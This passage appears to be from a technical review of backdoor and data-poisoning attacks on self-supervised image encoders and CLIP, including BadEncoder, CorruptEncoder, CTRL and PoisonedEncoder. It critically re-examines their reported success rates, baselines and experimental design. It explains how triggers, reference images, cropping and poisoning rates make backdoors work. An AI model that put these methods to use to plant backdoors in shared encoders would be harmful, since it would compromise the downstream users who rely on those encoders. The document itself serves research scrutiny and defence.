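The success rates hardly vary, unlike those in the poisoning results. But Saha and colleagues tested ten target classes, while this table has only one per dataset, so it cannot show a spread between classes. In one further run that does cover several classes, Jia and colleagues planted three backdoors in a single encoder, each with its own coloured square, and got 99.73% for airplane, 99.86% for horse and 100% for truck on STL-10.

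BadEncoder also attacked three downstream datasets at once. The attack success rate was 100% on SVHN and STL-10 and 93.35% on GTSRB, about five points lower than when GTSRB was attacked alone. One encoder can therefore have several success rates, one for each pair of dataset and target class.

Jia and colleagues measured only clean accuracy on tasks the attacker did not choose, so their results do not show what the trigger does on those tasks. Suppose the encoder maps triggered images to the features of a truck, and the victim uses it to classify traffic signs. The classifier has no truck class, so ASR cannot be computed. It would probably still give nearly every triggered sign the same wrong label, because their features are nearly identical.

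### Why SVHN's baseline is so high

Jia and colleagues attribute SVHN's baselines of 37.53% and 46.11% to the digit one being its most common class, but this explains only part of them. The digit one makes up 20% of the same 26,032 test images, according to a class breakdown in *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020).

Since the count includes real ones, a perfect classifier that ignored the white square would score 20%, and the rest must come from other digits. Setting $\pi = 0.20$ in $\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \pi\rho + (1-\pi)a$, and assuming that every real one keeps its label ($\rho = 1$), gives the smallest possible value for the other digits:

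$$a \geq \frac{0.3753 - 0.20}{0.80} \approx 0.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a \geq \frac{0.4611 - 0.20}{0.80} \approx 0.33.$$

So even without a backdoor, the classifiers label at least a fifth to a third of the other digits "one" when the white square is in the corner. These classifiers are right on fewer than 60% of clean images, and a weak classifier trained on unbalanced data tends to predict the most common label when its confidence is low. The square may also add to the errors by hiding part of the digit. Counting how often the clean classifier predicts "one" on images without the square would separate the two effects, but Jia and colleagues don't report that count.

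Counting only non-target images, as *Explainability Matters* (2021) does for backdoors in medical images, would remove the 20% from SVHN's baseline but not the rest. The backdoor still clearly works on SVHN, because by the same arithmetic an ASR of 99.14% means that at least 98.9% of the other digits become a one. The baseline would matter much more with a weaker attack. An ASR of 45% would show a large effect on GTSRB but none on SVHN with the STL-10 encoder. *GhostEncoder* (2023), a later injection attack, reports the baseline ASR only as a supplementary score.

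### Clean accuracy that goes up

Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves the accuracy of downstream classifiers. For each attacked encoder, they measured clean accuracy on all three downstream datasets, including the two non-target ones, and compared it with the clean encoder's, for a total of 18 comparisons. In the 12 comparisons on datasets other than SVHN, the two accuracies differ by at most 0.71 points. In the six on SVHN, the backdoored encoder is better by 8.5 to 10.8 points.

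BadEncoder suggests that SVHN may be a noisy dataset, with distracting digits at the sides of many pictures, and that the extra training may happen to produce better features for it. That may be right, but either way the gain means that the encoder's features for house numbers have changed a lot. The utility term could not prevent this, since it compares old and new features only on shadow images, which are photos of animals and vehicles.

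The amount of extra training seems to matter. SVHN accuracy rose to 69.32% with 50,000 shadow images but only to 62.32% with 10,000. Each epoch of the attack is one pass through the shadow dataset, so the larger set also means five times as many weight updates, roughly 39,000 compared with 7,800. Training the clean encoder further with the utility term alone and then scoring it on SVHN would test whether the backdoor contributes to the gain. The ablation without the pull comes close to this, but Jia and colleagues report it only for STL-10.

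"Utility preserved" is thus a fair description only in the sense that no user loses accuracy, since the encoder's behavior on clean images does change. A user who knew the clean encoder's SVHN score would notice a ten-point gain as easily as a ten-point loss. The gain can also distort averages: the CIFAR-10 encoder attacked for GTSRB is on average 3.6 points more accurate than the clean one over its three downstream tasks, and nearly all of that comes from SVHN.

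### Three photographs of a truck

Every result so far used a reference input that the downstream classifier built on the backdoored encoder labels correctly. Jia and colleagues state this condition in their set-up, then test what happens without it, using three photos of trucks from the web, with CIFAR-10 as the pre-training data and STL-10 as the downstream task.

| Reference input | Labelled "truck" by the downstream classifier | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | ASR |
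|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 0 (the default) | yes | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Truck 1 | no | 76.10% | 11.64% |
| Truck 2 | no | 75.63% | 0.23% |
| All three | not reported | 75.33% | 99.24% |

The pull term puts triggered images next to the reference input, so they get whatever label the reference input gets. If the cluster is tight, then roughly

$$\text{ASR} \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_1(f_1(r)) = t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

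A person would see a truck in all three pictures. The classifier, which works from features of a 32×32 version, puts two of them in another class, along with the triggered images.

The result for Truck 2, 0.23%, is below the baseline of 10.38%, but the attack must still have had a large effect. STL-10 has 8,000 test images, about 800 of them trucks, and 0.23% is about 18 images. So at most 18 real trucks were labeled "truck" with the square in the corner. On clean images the classifier gets roughly 600 of them right, if trucks are about as easy as the other classes. The backdoor very likely works as well as Truck 0's but causes images to be classified as something other than a truck. If the attacker had targeted the class that the classifier assigns to Truck 2, the same encoder might have scored close to 100%.

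Truck 1 is the more misleading case. Its ASR of 11.64% is so close to the baseline that a reader would think the encoder was clean, though the ASR alone cannot show that.

The headline rates therefore depend on a lucky or well-chosen photo. An attacker who picked one of these three at random would get an average ASR of 37.2%, though no single run would come close to that. Three photos are far too few to estimate how often a random one works. If web photos were as easy to classify as test images, the share that work should be close to the classifier's accuracy on the target class. STL-10's overall accuracy is 76%, which would suggest two successes out of three rather than one.

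Using all three photos brings the ASR back to 99.24%. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack works as soon as at least one reference input gets the right label. The geometry doesn't guarantee this. With several reference inputs the pull term averages over them, and for vectors $u, r_1, r_2, r_3$ of length one the sum of the similarities is

$$u \cdot r_1 + u \cdot r_2 + u \cdot r_3 = u \cdot (r_1 + r_2 + r_3),$$

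which is largest when $u$ points along the sum of the three. Triggered images should then settle at a compromise between the photos and not on top of the good one. Here the compromise lay in truck territory, or else the training moved the photos closer together until the classifier accepted them all. With other photos the two bad ones might have outvoted the good one.

Poisoning attacks can depend on the same condition. *CorruptEncoder* reports that ASR rises with the number of reference images, and also explains this by noting that the downstream classifier has to label some of them correctly.

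Later work can hide the problem by selecting which encoders to test. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) reused the BadEncoder code and target images and kept only encoders with an ASR above 99%. This is sensible for testing a detector on working attacks, but it excludes encoders like the one made with Truck 2, which misclassifies nearly every triggered truck.

### An older attack below the baseline

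Jia and colleagues compared BadEncoder with the Latent Backdoor Attack (LBA), a transfer-learning attack that plants a backdoor in a labelled "teacher" classifier and relies on the victim to build a new classifier from it. LBA needs labelled images from the downstream task, so they gave it the same reference input as BadEncoder plus 10% or 50% of the test images from the non-target classes. They scored both attacks on the remaining test images.

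| Downstream task | LBA, given 10% | LBA, given 50% | BadEncoder on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 7.14% | 12.63% | 98.73%, 98.81% |
| SVHN | 0.19% | 24.16% | 99.15%, 99.09% |
| STL-10 | 9.63% | 12.77% | 99.39%, 99.59% |

BadEncoder beats LBA by a wide margin, but LBA's 12.77% on STL-10 and 24.16% on SVHN are below what a trigger with no effect could score. Removing half of the non-target images raises the share of trucks in the STL-10 test set from 10% to about 18%, and the share of images of the digit one in SVHN from 20% to a third. A trigger with no effect would then score up to about 18% on STL-10, with a good classifier, and around a third or more on SVHN.

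On SVHN the trigger causes images of the digit one to be misclassified, and in the run with 10% of the images almost none of them get the right label. This looks like Truck 2, where the trigger has a strong effect but misses the target, though a trigger that merely spoils the picture could do the same. Jia and colleagues attribute LBA's weakness to the fact that it works through a teacher classifier, while BadEncoder changes the encoder directly. They don't report a baseline for the reduced test sets.

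### Shadow images, trigger size and the victim's settings

A third party who downloads an encoder may not have its training images, so Jia and colleagues tried three shadow datasets of 10,000 images each with the CIFAR-10 encoder: pre-training images, CIFAR-10 images it had not seen, and food photos from Food101.

| Downstream task | Pre-training images | Unseen CIFAR-10 images | Food photos |
|---|---|---|---|
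| GTSRB | 98.19% | 97.52% | 93.27% |
| SVHN | 98.30% | 98.06% | 84.80% |
| STL-10 | 99.55% | 99.43% | 98.15% |

When the shadow dataset held unseen images from the same source as the pre-training data, attack success fell by less than one point. When it held food photos, attack success fell by 1.4 points on STL-10 and 13.5 on SVHN. The encoder had learned to react to a white square on food photos, and SVHN's house numbers differ more from those than STL-10's photos of trucks and horses do. Someone who tested the food version only on STL-10 would conclude that the shadow dataset hardly matters.

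Adding shadow images raised the attack's success rate until the set was about 20% of the size of the pre-training data, after which the rate stayed high.

The trigger size needed also depends on the downstream task. With the CIFAR-10 encoder, the ASR was high from 3×3 pixels upwards on SVHN (0.9% of the image), from 5×5 on STL-10 (2.4%) and from 10×10 on GTSRB (9.8%). With the STL-10 encoder, however, 3×3 pixels were enough for GTSRB, so GTSRB does not always need a large trigger. Jia and colleagues do not explain the difference, and quoting a minimum trigger size without naming both the pre-training and downstream datasets would be unsafe.

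With the CIFAR-10 encoder, the default 10×10 trigger is just large enough for GTSRB and larger than necessary for the other two tasks, which may help explain why the main results are so even across tasks.

The victim's choices had less effect, at least on STL-10 with the default truck. Training the probe for 100 epochs instead of 500, or giving it a quarter of the neurons, changed the ASR by less than a quarter of a point. A learning rate ten times the default lowered it to 93.96%, the lowest in these tests, while clean accuracy stayed at about 77%. Jia and colleagues did not test a linear probe or fine-tuning, so their results are little guide to how the attack would perform against a user who does either.

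### Google's encoder and CLIP

Small encoders trained on CIFAR-10 are convenient to attack, but few people download them. Jia and colleagues repeated the attack on an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, and on the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Both take larger images, 224×224 pixels, so the researchers enlarged the white square to 50×50 pixels, or 5% of the area. The shadow dataset was 1% of ImageNet's training images for Google's encoder and the CIFAR-10 training images for CLIP, whose training data is not public.

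BadEncoder also used CLIP to build zero-shot classifiers, with "stop sign" as the target on GTSRB and "digit zero" on SVHN, instead of the priority sign and the digit one.

| Encoder and classifier | Downstream task | Clean accuracy | Baseline ASR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, MLP probe | GTSRB | 76.53% → 78.42% | 5.47% | 98.93% |
| Google, MLP probe | STL-10 | 95.66% → 95.68% | 10.24% | 99.99% |
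| Google, MLP probe | SVHN | 72.55% → 73.77% | 32.28% | 99.93% |
| CLIP, MLP probe | GTSRB | 82.36% → 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| CLIP, MLP probe | STL-10 | 97.09% → 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| CLIP, MLP probe | SVHN | 70.60% → 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | GTSRB | 29.83% → 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL-10 | 94.60% → 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | SVHN | 11.73% → 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

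Large encoders are no harder to attack than small ones, again provided that the reference inputs are good. SVHN accuracy rises by only 1.2 points for Google's encoder and falls slightly for CLIP's, which fits the idea that the earlier, larger gains came from extra training of weak encoders.

SVHN's baseline also shrinks, to 20.79% with an MLP probe on CLIP. That is close to the share of ones in the test set, so the white square causes few extra images to be classified as ones. Accuracy can't fully explain the drop, because Google's encoder is slightly more accurate on SVHN but has a baseline of 32.28%.

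The zero-shot STL-10 classifier loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy, the largest drop in any run with all three terms that Jia and colleagues tabulate. Its error rate rises from 5.4% to 7.2%, a third more mistakes. An MLP probe can adapt to small shifts in the backdoored encoder's features because it trains on them, but a zero-shot classifier compares the features with fixed sentence embeddings and cannot adapt.

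### A perfect score on a classifier that barely works

A zero-shot SVHN classifier ties with a few others for the highest ASR in the paper, 100%, but its accuracy is 11.73%, lower than the roughly 20% it would get by always answering "one". Its baseline is 53.55%, so the clean model labels more than half the triggered images "zero", although only 7% of SVHN's test images are zeros. By the same formula as before, at least half of the images that are not zeros get that label without any backdoor.

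The trigger makes the classifier label every image a zero, as the attacker intended. The classifier is then right only on the real zeros, so triggered accuracy is about 7%, compared with 11.16% on clean images. The attack therefore lowers accuracy by only about four points. On zero-shot STL-10, the same calculation gives a fall from 92.80% to about 10%, or 83 points, even though the two attack success rates differ by only 0.04 points.

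The SVHN result still confirms that the encoder places triggered digits close together, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker can choose the target label. The attack needs the classifier to give the reference input that label, which a classifier with 11.73% accuracy would normally be unlikely to do. If this classifier labels about half of all images "zero", with or without the trigger, it would probably label a photo of a zero correctly. Had the target been a digit that the classifier rarely predicts, the attack might have failed as it did with Truck 2. Jia and colleagues tested no other digit in this setting.

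An ASR is a poor measure of harm without the clean accuracy. This backdoor poses almost no practical danger, whatever its ASR, because nobody would deploy a digit classifier that gets almost nine in ten clean images wrong.

The classifier may also be worse than it needed to be. Its only design choice is the sentence for each class. For traffic signs, Jia and colleagues replaced the standard wording with one that gave better accuracy, but for SVHN they kept "A photo of a" followed by the class name. Other measurements of CLIP on SVHN vary a lot. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports 38.2% zero-shot for CLIP ViT-B/32. Jina AI's *Benchmark*, part of a software company's documentation, reports 13.5% for the same version and 30.3% for RN50.

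The gap between 38.2% and 13.5% for the same model probably comes from the sentences or from how the testers prepared the images. Rewording the sentence for each digit could therefore have changed this classifier's accuracy, its 53.55% baseline and perhaps even the label of the reference input, without any change to the encoder.

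## CorruptEncoder and CTRL (2022): poisoning scored on several downstream tasks

BadEncoder's near-perfect success rates came from an attacker who could retrain the encoder. Two attacks from 2022 tried to get similar rates by poisoning only the pre-training images. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues), published at a computer vision conference in 2024, introduced CorruptEncoder, and *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* introduced CTRL. Reported success rates for the two attacks range from 20% to 99% across several datasets. The target class and the poisoned images usually change along with the dataset, so the dataset alone may not explain the spread.

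### Why cropping can tie a trigger to an object

Suppose a training image shows a dog on one side and a coloured square on the other. Contrastive training compares two random crops of the image, and sometimes one crop contains the dog and the other contains the square. These crops share only background, so the encoder lowers its loss by giving the dog and the square similar features. After enough of these pairs, any image with the square gets dog-like features.

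Saha and colleagues pasted their trigger on ordinary photos of the target class. Zhang and colleagues argue that this limits the attack, because both crops of a photo may show the object. CorruptEncoder cuts the object out of its photo and puts it on an unrelated background, away from the trigger, so that more often one crop contains the object and the other contains the trigger.

This seems to contradict a test by Saha and colleagues, in which the attack almost disappeared when only one of the two variants had the trigger. But in that test both variants came from a photo of the target class, so the encoder could match them by the object and ignore the trigger. CorruptEncoder aims for pairs in which the crop with the trigger doesn't show the object, so an encoder that ignored the trigger would have only the background in that crop to use for matching.

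*CorruptEncoder* includes an ablation on this point. With MoCo v2's normal random variation, the ASR on one downstream task was 89.9%. Without cropping it was 2.0%, about the same as the clean encoder's 2.2%. With cropping but without the other changes, such as blurring, it was 69.3%. Both changes also damaged the encoder, whose clean accuracy fell from 61.2% to 31.1% without cropping and 44.7% without the rest. A weak classifier can lower the ASR by itself, but the third run suggests that this costs about 20 points, far fewer than the 88 lost without cropping. (The same paper proposes a defence that keeps the two crops close together.)

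### Why the classifier still has to recognise the object

CorruptEncoder, like BadEncoder with its three photos of trucks, works only if the downstream classifier labels the reference object correctly. Zhang and colleagues use three reference images per target class and acknowledge that the attack may fail if these images mainly show features shared by several classes.

The extended version, CorruptEncoder+, adds poisoned images that join a reference image to another photo of the same class, which should draw the reference object towards the rest of its class. On Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the basic attack had an ASR of 72.1%. One extra photo raised this to 79.7%, five to 93.6% and ten to 97.9%. The dataset, target class and total number of poisoned images stayed the same, so the basic attack's lower ASR was probably due more to the three reference images than to Pets. Counting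 how many of the three the classifier labels correctly would test this directly.

The extra images take up part of the poison budget. The ASR was 93.6% when they made up 130 of the 650 poisoned images but fell to 88.4% when they made up 390, presumably because only 260 images were left to carry the trigger.

An attack without a trigger provides more direct evidence. In *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022), the attacker chooses one clean picture and the wrong class it should receive, such as a certain stop sign to be classified as a speed limit. The poisoned images show that picture beside photos of the chosen class, so cropping again separates the two. With an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 as the downstream task, the attack succeeded every time for most target classes, but its success rate was 0.11 for "dog" and 0.56 for "monkey". The classifier correctly labelled only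 49.5% of dogs and 54.2% of monkeys, compared with an average of 71.5% for the other classes.

Each rate is based on nine attacks, with one success for "dog" and five for "monkey". The gap may be partly chance, since the classifier was almost equally bad at both classes.

### Four downstream tasks

Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes (ImageNet100-A). They added 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the data. The downstream tasks were ImageNet100-A itself, another 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes (ImageNet100-B), Pets, and Flowers. They trained a linear probe for each task and ran three other poisoning attacks for comparison. The figures are ASRs in per cent, averaged over three trials.

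| Downstream task | Target class | Clean encoder | Saha and colleagues' attack | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100-A | Greater Swiss Mountain dog | 0.4 | 5.5 | 28.8 | 76.7 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet100-B | African hunting dog | 0.4 | 14.3 | 20.5 | 53.2 | 89.9 |
| Pets | Havanese (a dog breed) | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35.4 | 45.8 | 72.1 |
| Flowers | lotus | 0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 44.4 | 89.0 |

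CorruptEncoder has the highest attack success rate (ASR) on every task, and its clean accuracy stays within 1.1 points of the clean encoder's. The text of *CorruptEncoder* reports an ASR below 10% for Saha and colleagues' attack, but the table lists 14.3% on ImageNet100-B. The attack's 5.5% on ImageNet100-A is not unusual, since Saha and colleagues' own ten MoCo v2 results with the same share of labels range from 1.5% to 27.7%.

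The ranking of the tasks changes with the attack. Pets is the hardest to attack with CorruptEncoder and the easiest with CTRL, so the table doesn't show that any of these datasets is resistant to poisoning in general.

### One encoder per task

By default, the attacker in *CorruptEncoder* picks one downstream task and one target class, and takes the three reference images from that task's test set. Each row of the table therefore comes from encoders poisoned with a different set of images. The ImageNet100-A and Pets rows differ in downstream dataset, target class (Swiss mountain dog versus Havanese) and reference images, so the 24-point gap between 96.2% and 72.1% combines the effects of all three.

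The probes were also trained on different amounts of data, with 10% of the labelled images for ImageNet100-A and the standard training sets for Pets and Flowers. Two of the attacks need 650 photos of the target class, and Pets and Flowers may not contain that many, so the experimenters made up the difference with duplicates. That alone might explain why Saha and colleagues' attack reaches only 1% on Flowers.

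In an appendix, *CorruptEncoder* scores one poisoned encoder on three downstream tasks drawn from ImageNet, all of which include the hunting dog class. This comes closer to isolating the dataset's effect.

| Task containing the hunting dog | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| First (the ImageNet100-B result above) | 60.8% | 89.9% |
| Second | 63.0% | 92.7% |
| Third | 64.5% | 90.4% |

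The text gives 91.6% and 90.1% for the last two, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In both versions, the ASR varies by less than three points when the encoder, trigger, target class and reference images stay fixed. But these tasks are all random subsets of the same photo collection, so the result doesn't show what the ASR would be on a different kind of dataset.

No experiment can fully separate the effect of the dataset from that of the target class, since Flowers has no Havanese class and Pets has no lotus class. The next best design is to test several target classes on each dataset and compare how much backdoor success varies within a dataset with how much it varies between datasets.

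### Four target classes on one task

Zhang and colleagues did the first half of this for ImageNet100-B. The ASRs are again in per cent.

| Target class | Clean encoder | Saha and colleagues' attack | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African hunting dog | 0.4 | 14.3 | 20.5 | 53.2 | 89.9 |
| Komondor (a dog breed) | 0 | 18.3 | 19.3 | 61.0 | 99.4 |
| Rottweiler | 0.3 | 8.0 | 37.8 | 7.3 | 90.6 |
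| Ski mask | 0.4 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 37.6 | 84.3 |

Subtracting the lowest ASR from the highest in each column of the two tables gives the following.

| Attack | Spread over four tasks | Spread over four target classes on one task |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' attack | 13.3 points | 10.3 points |
| CTRL | 17.4 points | 18.5 points |
| PoisonedEncoder | 32.3 points | 53.7 points |
| CorruptEncoder | 24.1 points | 15.1 points |

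For CTRL and PoisonedEncoder, changing the target class within one dataset changes the ASR at least as much as changing both the dataset and the target class. The comparison is rough because each group has only four values, but it means the four-task table cannot isolate the effect of the dataset, except perhaps for CorruptEncoder. Most of CorruptEncoder's extra spread comes from Pets, where a few more photos of Havanese nearly closed the gap.

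Judging by the komondor's baseline of 0%, *CorruptEncoder* probably leaves target-class images out of the ASR's denominator, though its definition doesn't mention this. A clean classifier would surely recognise a few of the 50 or so komondors in the test set, even with a small patch on each, so including them would put the baseline above zero.

The target class matters even more for encoders that learn from image-caption pairs. *CorruptEncoder* also reports a re-run of Carlini and Terzis's earlier attack on these encoders, again with ImageNet100-B as the downstream task. The attack pairs triggered images with captions that name the target class.

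| Target class | Clean encoder | Carlini and Terzis | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 1.0% | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| Ski mask | 1.4% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Rottweiler | 1.7% | 0% | 57.0% |
| Komondor | 0.3% | 0% | 60.9% |
| Lorikeet (a parrot) | 1.9% | 0.1% | 89.0% |

According to *CorruptEncoder*, the pre-training set had few captioned images of the last three classes, so the encoder had not learned what "komondor" looks like, and tying a trigger to that word did not produce a working backdoor. CorruptEncoder adds captioned images of the object itself. Testing only street signs and ski masks would have made the two attacks look equally good.

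### PoisonedEncoder's three scores

The PoisonedEncoder column needs careful reading because the original attack has no trigger. Liu and colleagues measure its success as the share of attacker-chosen images classified as the attacker-chosen class. For each setting, they ran ten trials, each with one random image from the downstream test set and one random wrong class. They used SimCLR, 50 reference images and a poisoning rate of 1%.

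| Pre-training data | STL-10 | Facemask | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The Facemask task is to detect whether a person is wearing a mask, and the EuroSAT task is to sort satellite pictures into ten classes. A difference of 0.1 is a single trial, so 0.8 and 0.7 are practically the same. The order of the three datasets is probably real, since it is the same for both encoders. Facemask may be the easiest to attack because it has only two classes, so any misclassified picture lands in the other one. Overall accuracy doesn't explain the order. With the CIFAR-10 encoder, the clean classifier is more accurate on EuroSAT (81.5%) than on STL-10 (71.8%), but the attack does worse on EuroSAT.

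Liu and colleagues also attacked all three tasks through a single encoder, using 1% poisoned images for each task. The attack success rates were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 with CIFAR-10, and 0.6, 1.0 and 0.4 with Tiny-ImageNet. So success rates can still differ between downstream tasks that share an encoder, although each task had its own chosen picture and target class. The rates fell when the three tasks shared a total of 1% poisoned images.

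Zhang and colleagues turned PoisonedEncoder into a backdoor attack by adding the patch trigger from their own attack, and got an ASR of 76.7% on ImageNet100-A. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, the paper that introduced CTRL, reports an ASR of only 1.0% to 1.4% for PoisonedEncoder on its own version of ImageNet-100, the same as for a clean encoder. It explains that PoisonedEncoder targets specific pictures and so doesn't generalise to every triggered image. Both results may be right. A rate quoted for "PoisonedEncoder" could refer to the original attack on ten chosen pictures, the version with Zhang and colleagues' trigger, or a test that the original attack was never meant to pass.

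### What the pre-training settings change

Zhang and colleagues call their attack "agnostic" to pre-training settings. They report high ASRs across all the pre-training set sizes, encoder architectures and learning methods they tested, with clean accuracy close to the clean encoder's. They also replaced the pre-training data while keeping ImageNet100-B as the downstream task. Each cell in this table from *CorruptEncoder* gives the backdoored encoder's clean accuracy, then the ASR.

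| Pre-training data | MoCo v2 | MSF |
|---|---|---|
| Another hundred ImageNet classes | 52.1%, 96.9% | 54.1%, 91.0% |
| MSCOCO (everyday scenes with several objects) | 56.9%, 93.4% | 58.0%, 93.5% |
| SUN397 (places) | 48.4%, 93.2% | 49.6%, 99.8% |

All six ASRs are above the default 89.9%, so the claim holds, at least for this target class. The highest ASR belongs to one of the weakest encoders, with clean accuracy below 50%, which complicates the idea that better classifiers are more vulnerable to the attack. The classifier needs to recognise the reference objects, and it can do that even with an encoder that is poor overall.

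The attacker's settings mattered more. The ASR rose with the poisoning rate and then levelled off. A multicoloured trigger had a higher ASR than plain white and purple ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its being rarer in the pre-training data. Triggers smaller than about 20 pixels across had a lower ASR.

### CTRL's trigger

CTRL avoids the cropping problem with a trigger that covers the whole image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to very fine. CTRL strengthens a few of the fine ones in the colour information, where people notice changes less than in brightness. This creates a faint repeating texture that is still present in a crop from any part of the image. The attacker adds this texture to photos of the target class.

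The CTRL paper used Saha and colleagues' attack to test how much it matters that the trigger survives cropping. When a small patch was placed at random positions, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 33.2% to 53.1%, depending on the learning method. When the patch was always in the lower right corner, which many crops miss, the rate was 10.5% to 11.2%, the same as with no attack.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* explains the link between trigger and class with a simple model. Assume that the features of a triggered image are a blend, $f(x \oplus e) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(e)$, where $\alpha$ measures how strongly the trigger shows. Write a plus sign for the second random variant of the same thing. Training raises the similarity between the two variants of a poisoned image, which is

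$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(e)\cdot f(e^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(e^+) + f(e)\cdot f(x^+)\big].$$

The first two terms compare the photo with itself and the trigger with itself. The last term creates the backdoor by rewarding the encoder for giving the trigger and the target-class photo similar features. Its weight, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, is small when the trigger is either very faint or so strong that it obscures the photo.

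The experiments support this. As the trigger's strength increased in the poisoned and test images together, the ASR rose to 100% and then fell back to 0%.

### CTRL on three datasets

The main experiment uses the same dataset for pre-training and the downstream task, and the attacker poisons 1% of it. The downstream classifier is an MLP probe. The figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Dataset | Attack | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
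|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 9.9 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| | Saha and colleagues' attack | 33.2 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| | CTRL | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| | Saha and colleagues' attack | 4.2 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| | CTRL | 68.8 | 42.3 | 83.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | none | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| | Saha and colleagues' attack | 10.2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| | CTRL | 20.4 | 37.9 | 39.2 |

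With SimCLR, CTRL drops from 85.3% on CIFAR-10 to 20.4% on ImageNet-100, and the learning method that is easiest to attack becomes the hardest.

The ASR counts the full test set, including the target class, which inflates it more on CIFAR-10, with ten classes, than on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100, with a hundred. The 1% poisoning rate also covers different shares of the target class. On CIFAR-10 it is 500 images, a tenth of the 5,000 in the class, while the 500 images on CIFAR-100 and 1,300 on ImageNet-100 are each about a whole class. If the poisoned images replace originals in the training set, the encoder trains on thousands of clean target-class images on CIFAR-10 and almost none on the other two.

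According to the paper's appendix, the probe was trained on 50 images per class from the *test* split, then evaluated for accuracy and ASR on the full test split. The probe's training images would therefore make up 5% of the test images for CIFAR-10, half for CIFAR-100, and all 5,000 for ImageNet-100. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 is only 42%, which seems low for a probe tested on its own training images, so the description may not be exact. If it is, the clean accuracies for ImageNet-100 are probably too high, and the effect on the ASR is hard to guess.

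CTRL's ASR varied by 47 points across four encoder architectures on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, although the paper describes the attack as insensitive to architecture. The ASR was 85.3% with ResNet-18, 79.8% with MobileNet-V2, 54.8% with SqueezeNet and 38.3% with ShuffleNet-V2. The choice of photos to poison matters about as much. In the same setting, the ASR was 85.3% with random photos, 57.1% with those nearest the centre of the class and 31.2% with a selection meant to cover the class evenly.

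### A stronger trigger at test time

CTRL's default trigger has a magnitude of 50 in the poisoned training images and 100 in the test images. The attacker wants the poisoned images to pass unnoticed in the training set, but has less reason for caution once the encoder is in use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* reports that, on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and a poisoning magnitude of 50, the ASR is 36% for a test trigger of 50 and 99% for one of 250. The headline claim of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 matches the result for the strongest trigger. With the default trigger, the ASR was between 61.9% and 85.3% across the three learning methods.

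A separate table in the same paper has 67.3% for what looks like the first of these settings, with a trigger of 50 and a frozen encoder. It is 31 points higher than the 36%, with no explanation. (Fine-tuning the whole encoder lowered the ASR by 2 to 15 points, depending on the trigger's strength.)

Raising the trigger's strength at test time does not affect clean accuracy, because the trigger is never added to clean images. An attacker could keep raising it until people notice the trigger. A comparison of CTRL with another attack should therefore state the test strength and also measure the clean encoder's ASR at that strength. Zhang and colleagues used a strength of 200 in their re-run. Chen and colleagues, who later re-ran both attacks, attribute the weakness of earlier poisoning to the fragile co-occurrence of trigger and object.

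### When the downstream task lacks the target class

CorruptEncoder's attacker takes reference images from the downstream task, so the target class is always among that task's labels. CTRL doesn't guarantee this. If the target class is missing, the attack success rate (ASR) is undefined, as it would be for a backdoor that targets the truck class when the downstream task is classifying traffic signs.

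On downstream tasks, CTRL measures how far accuracy falls when the trigger is added, which the paper terms an untargeted attack. The encoders were pre-trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the downstream tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. An encoder pre-trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-100 had 55.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 20.5% on triggered ones.

This measure detects harm that the ASR doesn't, such as the misclassifications caused by the backdoor built on BadEncoder's second truck photo. A user can also apply it without knowing what the attacker wanted.

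The fall can be turned into a rough equivalent of an ASR. Suppose the trigger sends a share $c$ of the images to one class and leaves the rest alone. With ten equal classes, a tenth of the captured images are still right by luck, so

$$0.205 = (1-c)\times 0.557 + c\times 0.10, \qquad c \approx 0.77.$$

On that assumption, the trigger captures about three quarters of the images. But the accuracy figures would be the same if the trigger scattered images over all ten classes.

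The larger problem is that a trigger also degrades the image. A texture over the whole image could confuse even a clean encoder, lowering the classifier's accuracy with no backdoor present. The CTRL experiments report the clean encoder's ASR, which is about 10% on CIFAR-10. This doesn't rule out such confusion, because ASR would be about 10% whether the trigger did nothing or made the classifier guess at random among the ten classes.

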